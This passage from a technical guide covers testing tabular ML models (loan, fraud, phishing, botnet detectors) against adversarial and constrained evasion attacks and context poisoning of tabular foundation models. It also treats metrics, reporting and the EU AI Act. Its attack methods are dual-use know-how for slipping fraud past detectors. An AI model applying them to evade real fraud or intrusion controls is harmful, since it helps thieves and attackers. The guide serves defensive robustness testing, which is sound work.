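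Another option is to try every possible attack. *Treant* (2019) does this for decision trees and reports that it was practical in its own experiments. All that matters is which side of each threshold a value falls on, so three columns with ten thresholds each have 11³, or 1,331, distinct combinations, but 16 such columns have about 46 quadrillion.

A proof that leaves out the constraints is still valid, because if no row flips the decision, no row that satisfies the constraints does either. But an adversarial example found without the constraints may be a row that could not exist. Most of these tools also handle only two classes, so they would need extra work for a model that assigns invoices to 200 clerks.

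#### Transfer from a neural network

Djilani and colleagues tested tree ensembles on rows that had fooled neural networks. On the loan data, rows made against VIME cut a random forest's robust accuracy from 64.6% to 6.5%. Attacking the forest directly with CAA, which on trees amounts to MOEVA alone, cut it only to 27.5%. On the phishing data, the direct attack was much stronger than transfer, cutting robust accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 76.3% for the best transfer from any of the five conventional networks. A tester should therefore run both attacks and count a row as a success if either one works.

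### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network, so CAPGD and MOEVA both work on it, but its prediction also depends on the labelled rows in its context. The tester has to treat those rows as part of the model: save them, keep them fixed, and change only the row to be scored. On phishing data, Djilani and colleagues did this with contexts of up to 10,000 rows:

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
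|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |

They simplified both models by using one internal copy instead of the usual four, whose outputs the software averages. This barely changed clean accuracy, but a company should attack the version it uses. Both models are also older than TabPFN-3.5.

Some systems choose a new context for each applicant, such as the most similar past customers. Changing the application then also changes the context, so the attack has to repeat the selection at every query. The gradient does not capture this effect because a past customer is either in the context or not, which is another reason to include a search such as MOEVA.

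Attacks that manipulate the context need a separate test. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a useful one, which it applied to TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. The test adds copies of the target row with the wrong label to the context. A control adds the same copies with the correct label, to show whether a flipped prediction comes from the false label or just from the extra rows. Exact copies are close to a worst case, since a group of borrowers could rarely match another applicant in every column.

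An attacker may not need to plant any data. The attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) changes only which rows enter the context and leaves every label and value unchanged. The test should therefore cover the code that selects the context and anyone who can influence it.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks because an attacker who wants one particular loan approved does not need to lower it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one form of poisoning lowered TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets from 0.854 to 0.828, and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. The foundation model looks no more exposed than the trees by this measure, but the averages do not measure how easily an attacker can change a single chosen prediction.

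### Checking that the attack works

Robust accuracy can be high because the model is strong or because the attack is weak. Four checks help to distinguish these cases, and even CAA fails some of them.

**An attack's success rate should not fall as its budget grows.** On the loan data, CAA cut one network's robust accuracy to 23.8% at a budget of 0.25 and to 2.2% at a budget of 1, but robust accuracy rose to 7.1% at a budget of 5. The likely cause is that CAPGD's first step is twice the budget. At a budget of 5, that step is 10, which is ten times the range of each column if columns run from 0 to 1, and ten steps may be too few to recover from it.

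If the attacker can change every column, nearly every attack should succeed once its budget is large enough. Simonetto and colleagues argued in 2021 that this must happen eventually, because even a genuine row from the other class would then be within reach. The argument does not hold when some columns are fixed. To test what the constraints permit, the tester can take a rejected loan application, copy in the changeable columns from a few hundred approved ones, and recompute the columns that depend on them. If the model approves any valid result, an attack with an unlimited budget should also succeed on that application.

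**More steps should make little difference.** Raising CAPGD's steps from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy under CAA by less than four percentage points in every case, so ten steps are nearly enough. But MOEVA's standard 100 generations are sometimes far too few. Against one network on the botnet data, robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, 24.1% after 200 and 0.0% after 1,000. In a similar case in the 2021 study, the probability of the critical class was still slowly falling when the search ended, a sign that the search may have been too short. Testers should record this probability for failed attacks as well as counting successes.

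A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one. The direct attack on the random forest fails this check on loans, where examples transferred from VIME beat it by 21 percentage points. The direct attack on TabICL fails narrowly on phishing, where it reduced accuracy to 20.2% while rows made against a conventional network reduced it to 17.5%.

### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

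A model's gradients are hidden if they vanish or point in useless directions even though the model is easy to fool. The result for TabICL on the phishing data fits this description. Its accuracy under CAPGD alone was 82.9%, which looks fairly robust, but adding the genetic search reduced it to 20.2%.

A defence can have the same effect. The 2021 defence by Simonetto and colleagues adds columns that equal 1 when exactly one of two existing columns is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average income is 70,000 and the average loan is 15,000. Our applicant is below both averages, so the new column is 0. If the applicant claims an income of 75,000, the column must change to 1 or the row is invalid. This rule has no useful gradient. On loans, the success rate of the constrained gradient attack fell from 9.85% to zero, while MOEVA's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%.

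Both attacks accounted for the new columns, but MOEVA as described treats the new rule as one more penalty and must satisfy it by trial and error. An attacker could instead recompute the column after every change, as CAPGD's repair does for the instalment, so the true success rate may be higher than 80.43%. On the botnet data, the same defence cut MOEVA's success against a neural network from 100% to zero but did not help a random forest. A tester should repeat the attack with the columns recomputed before crediting the defence with this drop.

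Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that attacks should be designed around the defence they test. For tabular data, adapting the attack is often simple. If the lender rounds incomes, the attack should round them before querying the model. If an anomaly detector screens applications, its score can be a fourth objective for MOEVA to minimise. If a defence replaces the context of a foundation model, the attack has to be run against the new context, because rows made against the old one may understate the risk.

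### An order of work for a small computing budget

Suppose a tester has 1,000 rows to attack and a model that scores 1,000 rows a second. Running MOEVA on all of them takes 10 million queries, or nearly three hours. If a cheaper attack first succeeds on 700 rows, MOEVA needs only 50 minutes for the rest. The following order makes use of this:

1. Write a separate program that checks each altered row for a wrong decision, broken rules and distance. Run it on unaltered rows first, where it should report no successful attacks.
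2. Run the cheapest suitable attack on every row. For a neural network or foundation model, that is CAPGD with ten steps. For a tree ensemble, it is a search through the leaves with a constraint check.
3. Train a small neural network on the same data, attack it with CAPGD, and try the resulting rows on the real model. For tree ensembles this costs little and may succeed where the direct attack fails.
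4. Run MOEVA with its standard settings on the rows that are left.
5. Pick 50 of the remaining rows at random and give MOEVA 1,000 generations on each. If it succeeds on many of them, the standard search was too short and all the remaining rows need the longer one. If it succeeds on none, the longer search would probably succeed on no more than about 6% of the rest.
6. For a tree ensemble, run the integer program on the same 50 rows with a time limit, such as ten minutes each. Record how many rows the solver proves safe, how many it breaks and how many it leaves undecided.
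7. If the model has a defence, adapt the attack to it and repeat steps 2 to 5. When time is short, this is a better use of it than running the unadapted attack on more rows.

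## Computing and reporting the result

Once the attacks have run, the tester knows for every row whether the model still decides correctly. The same attack can look harmless or disastrous depending on how the tester summarises these outcomes.

Suppose a bank tests a fraud model on 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model catches 80 of the frauds and raises 99 false alarms. An attacker then disguises the 80 frauds that the model caught, and 60 of them get through.

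| Measure | Definition | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions out of 10,000 | 98.81% | 98.21% |
| Recall | Frauds caught out of 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | Frauds caught out of all alarms | 44.7% | 16.8% |
| Attack success rate | Frauds freed out of the 80 caught before | – | 75% |

When the critical class is rare, successful attacks on it barely change accuracy but clearly lower recall. Recall under attack is robust accuracy computed on the critical class alone, which is how Simonetto and colleagues compute robust accuracy in TabularBench.

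Unsuitable performance measures are common in security research. Arp and colleagues found this problem in a third of the 30 papers they checked, and it was at least partly present in more than half.

The recall of 20% applies only if every fraudster attacks the model. If only one in ten does, the bank can expect to catch about 74 of the 100 frauds. A bank rarely knows what share of fraudsters attack the model, so it should report the 20% and state the assumption that all of them do.

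The attack success rate also depends on what the tester counts:

- **Frauds the model already missed.** If the tester attacks all 100 frauds and counts the 20 that the model missed anyway, the rate rises to 80%.
- **Rows without a result.** Dyrmishi and colleagues define the rate as a share of the adversarial examples generated. If the attack program gives up on 10 of the 80 frauds and returns nothing for them, this definition gives 60 out of 70, or 86%.
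- **Several versions of one row.** Ghamizi and colleagues generated about 13,000 valid adversarial examples for the bank's overdraft model, but these came from only 8.45% of the overdrafts. The tester should count original rows, however many successful versions each one has.

### False alarms

If 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that labels every payment as fraud has perfect robust accuracy on the critical class, but it also raises 9,900 false alarms, and its precision is 1%.

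One loan model trained by Simonetto and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 100% because it rejects every application, although only 20.1% of the borrowers in the test data defaulted. On the intensive-care data, ten models reached 100% by predicting that every patient would die. The study leaves these collapsed models out of its main text and lists them in the appendix.

A leaderboard that ranks by robust accuracy can put a nearly useless model first. A 2024 screenshot of the TabularBench leaderboard lists seven versions of one network, STG, on the botnet data. The top version has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 1.3%. It raises about 78 false alarms for every botnet row it detects, or roughly 31,000 on a test set of 55,000 rows. The same network without any defence has a robust accuracy of 95.3% and a precision of 98.2%.

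A fair comparison therefore holds the false alarm rate constant. The tester sets each model's threshold so that, for instance, 1% of honest payments trigger an alarm, and then compares recall under attack. The threshold should be chosen on separate validation rows, because Arp and colleagues warn that choosing it on the test data makes the results too optimistic.

Suppose a defence raises recall under attack from 20% to 50% but increases the number of false alarms from 99 to 594. The tester should lower the undefended model's threshold until it also produces 594 false alarms, then attack it again. If its recall under attack is now 45%, the defence contributes only five percentage points.

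Measures that average over all thresholds, such as ROC AUC, can hide large differences at the threshold a company uses. Arp and colleagues compared two detectors of vulnerable source code with AUCs of 0.984 and 0.986. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, one found 81.8% of the vulnerabilities and the other 96.3%.

Precision depends on how common fraud is in the test data. A model with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 98.8% if half the payments are fraudulent, 44.7% if 1% are, and 12% if 0.17% are. In many test sets, the critical class is far more common than in real traffic. For example, it makes up half the rows in TabularBench's phishing data. The tester should recompute precision using the share of the critical class that the company sees in practice.

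For a single number that covers both kinds of error, Simonetto and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of frauds caught, TN the legitimate payments let through, FP the false alarms and FN the frauds missed. A perfect model has an MCC of 1. The bank's model scores 0.59 before the attack and 0.17 under attack. Software reports 0 for a model that flags everything. MCC is a useful warning sign, but like precision it changes with the share of fraud in the data.

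### Money lost

None of these measures distinguishes a fraud of 20 euros from one of 2,000. Ghamizi and colleagues' search for large overdrafts does consider the amount, treating anything up to 1,000 currency units as irrelevant. At the bank they studied, employees review the overdrafts the model rejects, while approved ones go straight through. A wrong rejection therefore takes some staff time, while a wrong approval can lose the bank the whole overdraft.

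A tester can add up both kinds of cost. Suppose the average fraud is 200 euros and each false alarm costs the bank 5 euros:

| Model | Missed frauds | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model, no attack | 20 × 200 = 4,000 | 99 × 5 = 495 | 4,495 |
| Fraud model, under attack | 80 × 200 = 16,000 | 99 × 5 = 495 | 16,495 |
| Model that flags everything | 0 | 9,900 × 5 = 49,500 | 49,500 |

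Ranking two attacks by the money lost instead of by success rate can also reverse their order. An attack that gets 60 frauds worth 50 euros each past the model has a success rate of 75% and costs the bank 3,000 euros. Another that gets only 15 past it, worth 2,000 euros each, has a success rate of 19% but costs the bank 30,000 euros.

The tester should use the amount in the altered row. If a thief can get a payment of 2,000 euros approved only by cutting it to 300, the bank loses 300. The tester should also subtract any money the bank usually recovers from the total.

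### How certain is the result?

The test has 10,000 rows, but the attack success rate rests on only 80 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a share, shows how much chance could have affected it:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.75, n = 80 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 65% to 83%. With 800 frauds instead of 80, it would run from 72% to 78%. If the attack had failed on all 80 frauds, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

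The interval assumes that the frauds are independent. If all 80 came from ten stolen cards, they would resemble each other and the true uncertainty would be larger. The tester can allow for this by resampling whole cards instead of single payments.

Attacks with random steps add another source of variation. Simonetto and colleagues ran their attacks with five random seeds. On the loan data, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below one percentage point for every model. For one network on the botnet data, it was 4.9 points around an average of 40.8%, so a single run could easily have given 36% or 46%.

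Neither calculation allows for the possibility that a better attack would succeed more often.

### Rows that break a rule

Suppose the attack on the fraud model initially got 72 of the 80 frauds approved, but 12 of the altered rows broke a rule. The success rate of 75% treats those 12 as failures. Other ways of counting them give very different results:

| Treatment of invalid rows | Calculation | Success rate |
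|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Repair them and test again; 5 of the 12 still pass | 65 / 80 | 81% |
| Discount by distance, typical row close to the original | 90% × 1 | 90% |
| Discount by distance, typical row far from the original | 90% × 0.1 | 9% |

TabularBench counts invalid rows as failures, so an attack that nobody could carry out never counts as a success. But this can make a model look safe when the attack only failed because its rows broke the rules. At the bank that Ghamizi and colleagues studied, the older attack had a 0% success rate under this method, although valid adversarial examples existed. Repairing the invalid rows and retesting them recovers some of these missed attacks.

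AURORA discounts the success rate only beyond a threshold distance. At twice the threshold, only a tenth of the success rate remains, and even less remains further out. The figures Silva and colleagues published match a single factor for each attack, computed from the median distance, so the discount applies equally to valid and invalid rows. In the table, it either leaves all 12 invalid rows counted in full or removes most of the 60 valid ones.

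In the same study, the measured success rate depended heavily on how impossible rows were treated. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's final decisions, made an intrusion detector classify every malicious row as harmless. But most of the altered rows were impossible, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Discounting by distance cut the success rate from 100% to 0.14%. When the researchers repaired the rows and tested them again, 48.3% still succeeded. Reporting only the 0.14% would therefore understate the threat, because a simple repair turns nearly half of the attack's rows into ones that pass the basic checks.

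The best main figure comes from repairing rows during or after the attack, retesting them, and counting any that still break a rule as failures. The report should also give the success rate before repair, because a large gap between the two rates shows that the attack often produced rows that broke the rules.

### AURORA's single score

AURORA combines its results into one score from 0 to 100. Silva and colleagues demonstrated it on a CatBoost model that sorts network traffic into harmless connections and several kinds of attack. They gave the model 1,000 rows with four columns: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. The model classified 737 rows as malicious.

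The score has three parts, all in percent:

- **Attack success** is the share of the 737 malicious rows that an attack turns into "harmless", after the discount.
- **Misclassification** is the share of all 1,000 rows whose prediction changes, after the discount.
- **Deterioration** is the relative loss of accuracy, (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy, without any discount.

The formula is

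score = 100 − (attack success + misclassification + deterioration) / 3

A score above 80 counts as "very robust", and a score of 20 or less as "not robust". AURORA reports both an average over all attacks and a worst case, which takes the highest value of each part.

The researchers tested the model with two sets of attacks. The first contained A2PM, a method designed for tables, and three general attacks modified to repair the rows. The second contained the same three attacks without the repair, much as image researchers would use them.

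| Attacks | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables | 65 (robust) | 13 (not robust) |
| Unadapted | 83 (very robust) | 73 (robust) |

All four scores describe the same model. Silva and colleagues present the scores of 83 and 73 as a warning that a user may misjudge a model by testing it with the wrong methods, and say nobody should treat them as an absolute evaluation.

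#### Where the worst-case scores come from

The table below recomputes the two published worst cases and adds two variants that change only the discount.

| Worst case | Attack success | Misclassification | Deterioration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables | 84.53 | 89.20 | 88.62 | 13 |
| Unadapted, as published | 0.14 | 0.12 | 81.07 | 73 |
| Unadapted, no discount | 100 | 81.8 | 81.07 | 12 |
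| Unadapted, discount on all three parts | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 99.9 |

Without a discount for impossible rows, the unadapted attacks make the model look as weak as the table-specific ones do, while a consistent discount makes it look almost invulnerable. The published score of 73 falls in between because deterioration still counts every impossible row in full. Silva and colleagues leave deterioration undiscounted because it mixes clean and attacked data, and a penalty would blur the two. But the resulting score has no clear meaning as a measure of security. If nearly all altered rows are impossible, the test does not show how robust the model is, and the report should call the result inconclusive.

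The threshold for the discount is also lenient. It allows a distance of 2 for each categorical column, plus the typical size of the numeric values, and changing a category adds a distance of exactly 2. An attack can therefore change both the protocol and the connection state of every row without penalty. The repair checks each column separately, so it could let through a UDP connection that ends in a reset, although only TCP connections do.

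#### Averaging in failed attacks

One of the attacks, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates gradients from queries and finds none on a tree ensemble, so it altered no rows. AURORA's average nevertheless counts these failures as robustness. Leaving the attack out lowers the average for the table-specific attacks from 65 to about 54, and the rating from "robust" to "moderately robust". The average for the unadapted attacks falls from 83 to about 75. Adding more attacks that do not work would raise a model's score further.

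The worst case avoids this problem, although AURORA's version does not combine the rows on which different attacks succeed.

The score has other weaknesses. When clean accuracy is close to 100%, misclassification and deterioration measure almost the same thing, so the score counts it twice. Both also include errors that don't help an attacker, such as confusing one kind of attack with another. A model that gives every row the same label would also get a perfect score of 100.

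The published discounted misclassification rate for Boundary Attack, 10.2%, is probably a misprint, because it is higher than the undiscounted rate of 9.4% and a discount can never raise a rate. The study's table of predictions shows 94 changed rows out of 1,000, which confirms the undiscounted rate. The discrepancy changes the score by less than a tenth of a point.

A security team would learn more from a plainer summary: A2PM disguised 623 of 737 malicious connections as harmless, a success rate of 84.5% with an interval of 82% to 87%. It took less than a second, while Boundary Attack ran for over six minutes and succeeded on 12%. Two of the four researchers helped invent A2PM, but they published the altered rows, so others can check the result. The model may have been easier to fool because the data had few columns. Arp and colleagues note that an attacker may more easily evade a model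 that relies on only a few features.

### What to report

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the tester tried, what happened and what remains unknown. The entries on the right continue the fraud example with invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A thief wants a stolen card's payment approved, has no access to the model, and can change the amount, time, device and email domain |
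| Data | 10,000 payments from the three months after the training period, 100 of them fraudulent |
| Rules and their violation rate | 40 rules from the payment system's documentation; 0.2% of unaltered payments and 1 of the 100 frauds break at least one |
| Result without an attack | Recall 80%, with 99 false alarms among 9,900 honest payments |
| Budget curve | Recall of 80% with no attack, 58% if the thief spends up to 1 euro, 31% at 10 euros, 20% at 30 euros or more |
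| Worst case per row, over all attacks | The model still catches 20 frauds whichever of three attacks the thief uses; the best single attack leaves 27 |
| Uncertainty | Combined success rate 75%, 95% interval 65–83%; the best single attack varied between 64% and 68% over five runs |
| Invalid rows | 90% success before enforcing the rules, 75% after |
| Money | Losses rise from 4,000 to 16,000 euros |
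| Run time and queries | Six hours in total; limit of 10,000 queries per row; successful attacks needed 900 queries at the median |
| Known gaps | No attack altered the card's earlier payments; nobody tested poisoning |

A paper should report more than the median number of queries. If the bank blocks a card after 20 declined payments, readers need to know how many attacks succeed within 20 queries, and that count may be close to zero even when the median is 900. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that computing time and memory may also limit a real attacker.

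Run time also shows whether a search finished. Ghamizi and colleagues tried Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method on a public credit dataset with about half as many columns as the bank's, and after 20 hours it had found no valid adversarial example. The report should list rows whose search did not finish as undecided.

The report should describe known gaps specifically enough for the next tester to know where to start, for example by stating that no attack altered the card's earlier payments. If confidentiality allows, the tester should keep the altered rows and the attack settings so that others can recompute the results with different rules.

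### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. The article does not prescribe an attack to test, an attacker's budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

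Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The lender's model in the loan example would therefore be high-risk. The bank's fraud model would not fall into the credit-scoring category, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from it.

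As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for credit assessment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write standards for how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes these standards in its Official Journal, providers that follow them will be presumed to conform, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. But the new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late. A lender may therefore have to justify its own choice of attacks, rules and budget.

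A system that enters service before the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that keeps its current scoring model may therefore stay outside the rules, but it would probably have to comply if it replaced a tree ensemble with a foundation model in 2028.

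## What evaluations have found about models and defences

Neural networks with almost the same accuracy on unaltered rows can have very different accuracy under attack. Adversarial training often makes a vulnerable network much more robust, but some of the networks with the highest published robustness also flag most legitimate cases. Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark.

### How TabularBench works

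In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy compared more than 200 versions of five neural networks. They found only five datasets that were public, came from real applications, had two classes and had known rules linking their columns.

| Data | Rows | Columns | Rules linking columns | Share in the critical class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
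| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | about half |
| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

The five networks differ in design and training. TabTransformer relates categorical columns to one another using attention, the mechanism behind language models. TabNet processes data in steps and selects which columns to use at each step. STG learns gates that switch columns off, RLN learns how strongly to regularise each weight, and VIME is first trained on unlabelled rows.

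The models perform almost equally well on unaltered rows. Their ROC AUCs differ by at most 0.017 on any dataset, and XGBoost scores about the same or slightly higher.

Each network received either standard or adversarial training. The training data was either real rows alone or an equal mix of real rows and synthetic rows made by one of six methods. Five of these methods are generative models, including CTGAN and TVAE. The sixth, Cutmix, builds a new row by mixing the columns of two real rows from the same class. This gives 14 training setups for each network, all tested on real rows.

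The attack was CAA, with its standard settings and an L2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy in the main results means recall on the critical class.

### Results with and without adversarial training

The table shows accuracy on the critical class before and after the attack, in percent, for networks trained without synthetic rows.

| Data | Training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
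| Loans | Standard | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| Loans | Adversarial | 73.9 → 70.3 | 69.5 → 63.0 | 65.5 → 10.4 | 15.6 → 12.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Phishing | Standard | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| Phishing | Adversarial | 93.9 → 56.7 | 95.2 → 56.2 | 93.4 → 69.8 | 94.3 → 90.0 | 99.5 → 91.8 |
| Botnet | Standard | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
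| Botnet | Adversarial | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.3 → 97.1 | 95.1 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Intensive care | Standard | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 63.8 | 79.8 → 5.3 |
| Intensive care | Adversarial | 77.3 → 65.1 | 78.0 → 66.6 | 72.1 → 52.1 | 62.6 → 45.2 | 98.4 → 58.4 |

A lender that tested these networks only on unaltered loans would see them score within about three percentage points of each other. But under attack, STG still catches more than half of the bad loans, while the other four catch between 0% and 8%.

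On loan data, adversarial training raises TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. The share of good borrowers wrongly rejected, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, rises from 38% to 45% for TabTransformer but only from 37% to 39% for RLN.

Adversarial training improved robustness in 18 of the 25 pairs of dataset and network that Simonetto and colleagues tested, left it unchanged in two and reduced it in five. This contradicts their statement that it improves robustness in all cases. The robustness of the STG network on loans fell from 53.6% to 12.1%, mainly because the retrained network caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

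The paper's main table gives 50.3% for STG on intensive care with standard training, but its appendix gives 63.8%. The lower figure is identical to VIME's in the same row, so it's probably a copying error, and the table above uses the appendix figure. With that figure, adversarial training lowered STG's score on intensive care by about 19 percentage points instead of five.

On the malware dataset, every network kept a robust accuracy of at least 92%, with or without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. That claim is too strong, because the genetic search makes about 10,000 queries per row and the data has 24,222 columns, so the search could not try changing each column once. Their other suggestion, to use this dataset to evaluate future attacks, seems to fit the result better.

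### What the false alarms reveal

The benchmark's appendix lists precision, overall accuracy and MCC on unaltered rows. Readers can use these to calculate how many legitimate addresses each phishing model flags.

| Network | Standard training: robust accuracy | Legitimate addresses flagged | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Legitimate addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 6% | 56.7% | 8% |
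| RLN | 10.8% | 6% | 56.2% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 7% | 69.8% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 9% | 90.0% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 5% | 91.8% | 59% |

STG's rise from 58.0% to 90.0%, which looks like one of the best results in the benchmark, may come partly from flagging more addresses. Its false alarms more than doubled, to 22% of legitimate addresses. A model that flags more addresses is harder to evade even if it is no better at telling phishing from legitimate addresses, because the attacker has to change an address further to get it past the model. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody attacked the undefended STG at a threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

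The ranking changes when models are compared at similar false alarm rates. Undefended STG is then about as robust as adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN. Of all 70 phishing detection models, including those trained on synthetic rows, none that flags fewer than 10% of legitimate addresses exceeds VIME's robust accuracy of 69.8%. A version of TabNet has the highest robust accuracy on this data, 95.2%, but it flags 77% of legitimate addresses.

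Adversarially trained TabNet shows how little a high or low robust accuracy can mean on its own:

| Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Precision | MCC | Behaviour on unaltered rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.035 | Flags two connections out of about 55,000, one correctly |
| Loans | 0.0% | 0.0% | none flagged | 0 | Approves every loan |
| Phishing | 99.5% | 91.8% | 62.6% | 0.495 | Flags 59% of legitimate addresses |
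| Intensive care | 98.4% | 58.4% | 9.0% | 0.003 | Predicts death for 98% of the survivors |

The botnet version of TabNet has an ROC AUC of 0.978, so it still ranks botnet traffic well above normal traffic. But it detects almost no botnet traffic because nearly all of its scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold. Moving the threshold would probably restore most of its recall, but the attack would then have to be run again. The published figure of 0.2% does not show whether TabNet is fragile or robust.

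### Synthetic training data

Synthetic rows sometimes help a great deal. On loans, adversarial training alone raised VIME's robust accuracy only to 10.4%, but adding rows from TVAE raised it to 66.1%. The same combination brings four very different networks to almost the same place:

| Network | No defence: robust accuracy | Good loans rejected | Adversarial training with TVAE rows: robust accuracy | Good loans rejected |
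|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 38% | 66.5% | 40% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 37% | 64.3% | 38% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 36% | 66.1% | 39% |
| STG | 53.6% | 36% | 67.8% | 39% |

On this dataset, the choice of defence matters far more than the choice of network. The exception is TabNet, which again approves every loan with TVAE rows. The defence looks somewhat better in the table than it should, because the generator was picked after the results were known. A lender should choose the generator using validation rows, then attack the test rows only once.

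No generator of synthetic rows works best for every dataset and network. Simonetto and colleagues found that Cutmix, the simplest method, was most often the best, but only in seven of 20 pairs of dataset and network. In four pairs, adversarial training worked best without synthetic rows. On the phishing dataset, adding rows generated by TVAE lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained VIME from 69.8% to 63.6%.

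Their other recommendation, CTGAN as the best generator for performance on unaltered rows, is weaker because they judge performance by recall. On loans, CTGAN rows raised STG's recall from 66% to 84%, but also raised the share of good borrowers it rejected from 36% to 58%. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell slightly for all five networks, so CTGAN mostly made the models stricter.

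### Does an ordinary attack predict the result of a constrained one?

Simonetto and colleagues also ran an attack that ignores the rules linking columns. On the phishing dataset, a tester who relied on it would have ranked the models in almost entirely the wrong order. The ranking is by robust accuracy after standard training.

| Network | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that respects them |
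|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% |

The appendix reports the relationship across all the training methods as a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Each column gives the correlation with robust accuracy under the constrained attack.

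| Data | Clean accuracy, standard training | Unconstrained attack, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Unconstrained attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loans | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Phishing | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Intensive care | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The paper concludes that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated under standard training. This fits the results for botnets and loans, where the correlations are too small to distinguish from chance. The correlations for phishing and intensive care are statistically significant, so there is some relation, but it is much too weak to reliably predict one kind of robustness from the other. A correlation of 0.62 means that one result accounts for about 38% of the variation in the other.

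In the botnet and loan rows, clean accuracy and the unconstrained attack have exactly the same correlations, because the unconstrained attack had practically no effect on these datasets. RLN still caught 68.3% of bad loans after the unconstrained attack, because nearly every altered loan would break the annuity formula and be scored as a failed attack. The constrained attack reduced the share caught to 0.0%.

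The experiment is therefore strong evidence against one common shortcut: running an ordinary attack, discarding the impossible rows and reporting the result as robustness. It doesn't test the other shortcut, counting impossible rows as successful attacks.

The high correlations under adversarial training deserve some suspicion too. On botnet data, two TabNet models catch 0.2% and 1.5% of the botnet rows with or without an attack, while nearly all the other models stay above 94%. Two such outliers can produce a correlation close to 1 by themselves. The relationship is much looser among the remaining models. For example, one version of VIME drops from 95.1% to 85.5% under attack. A tester shouldn't conclude from these correlations that adversarial training makes constrained attacks unnecessary.

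### What the benchmark leaves out

TabularBench has no attack results for tree ensembles, and includes XGBoost only in the comparison on unaltered rows. All five tasks have two classes because Simonetto and colleagues found no public data with more classes and known constraints, although their attacks can handle more than two. The benchmark also does not test models that read text in cells, such as product descriptions or free-text payment references.

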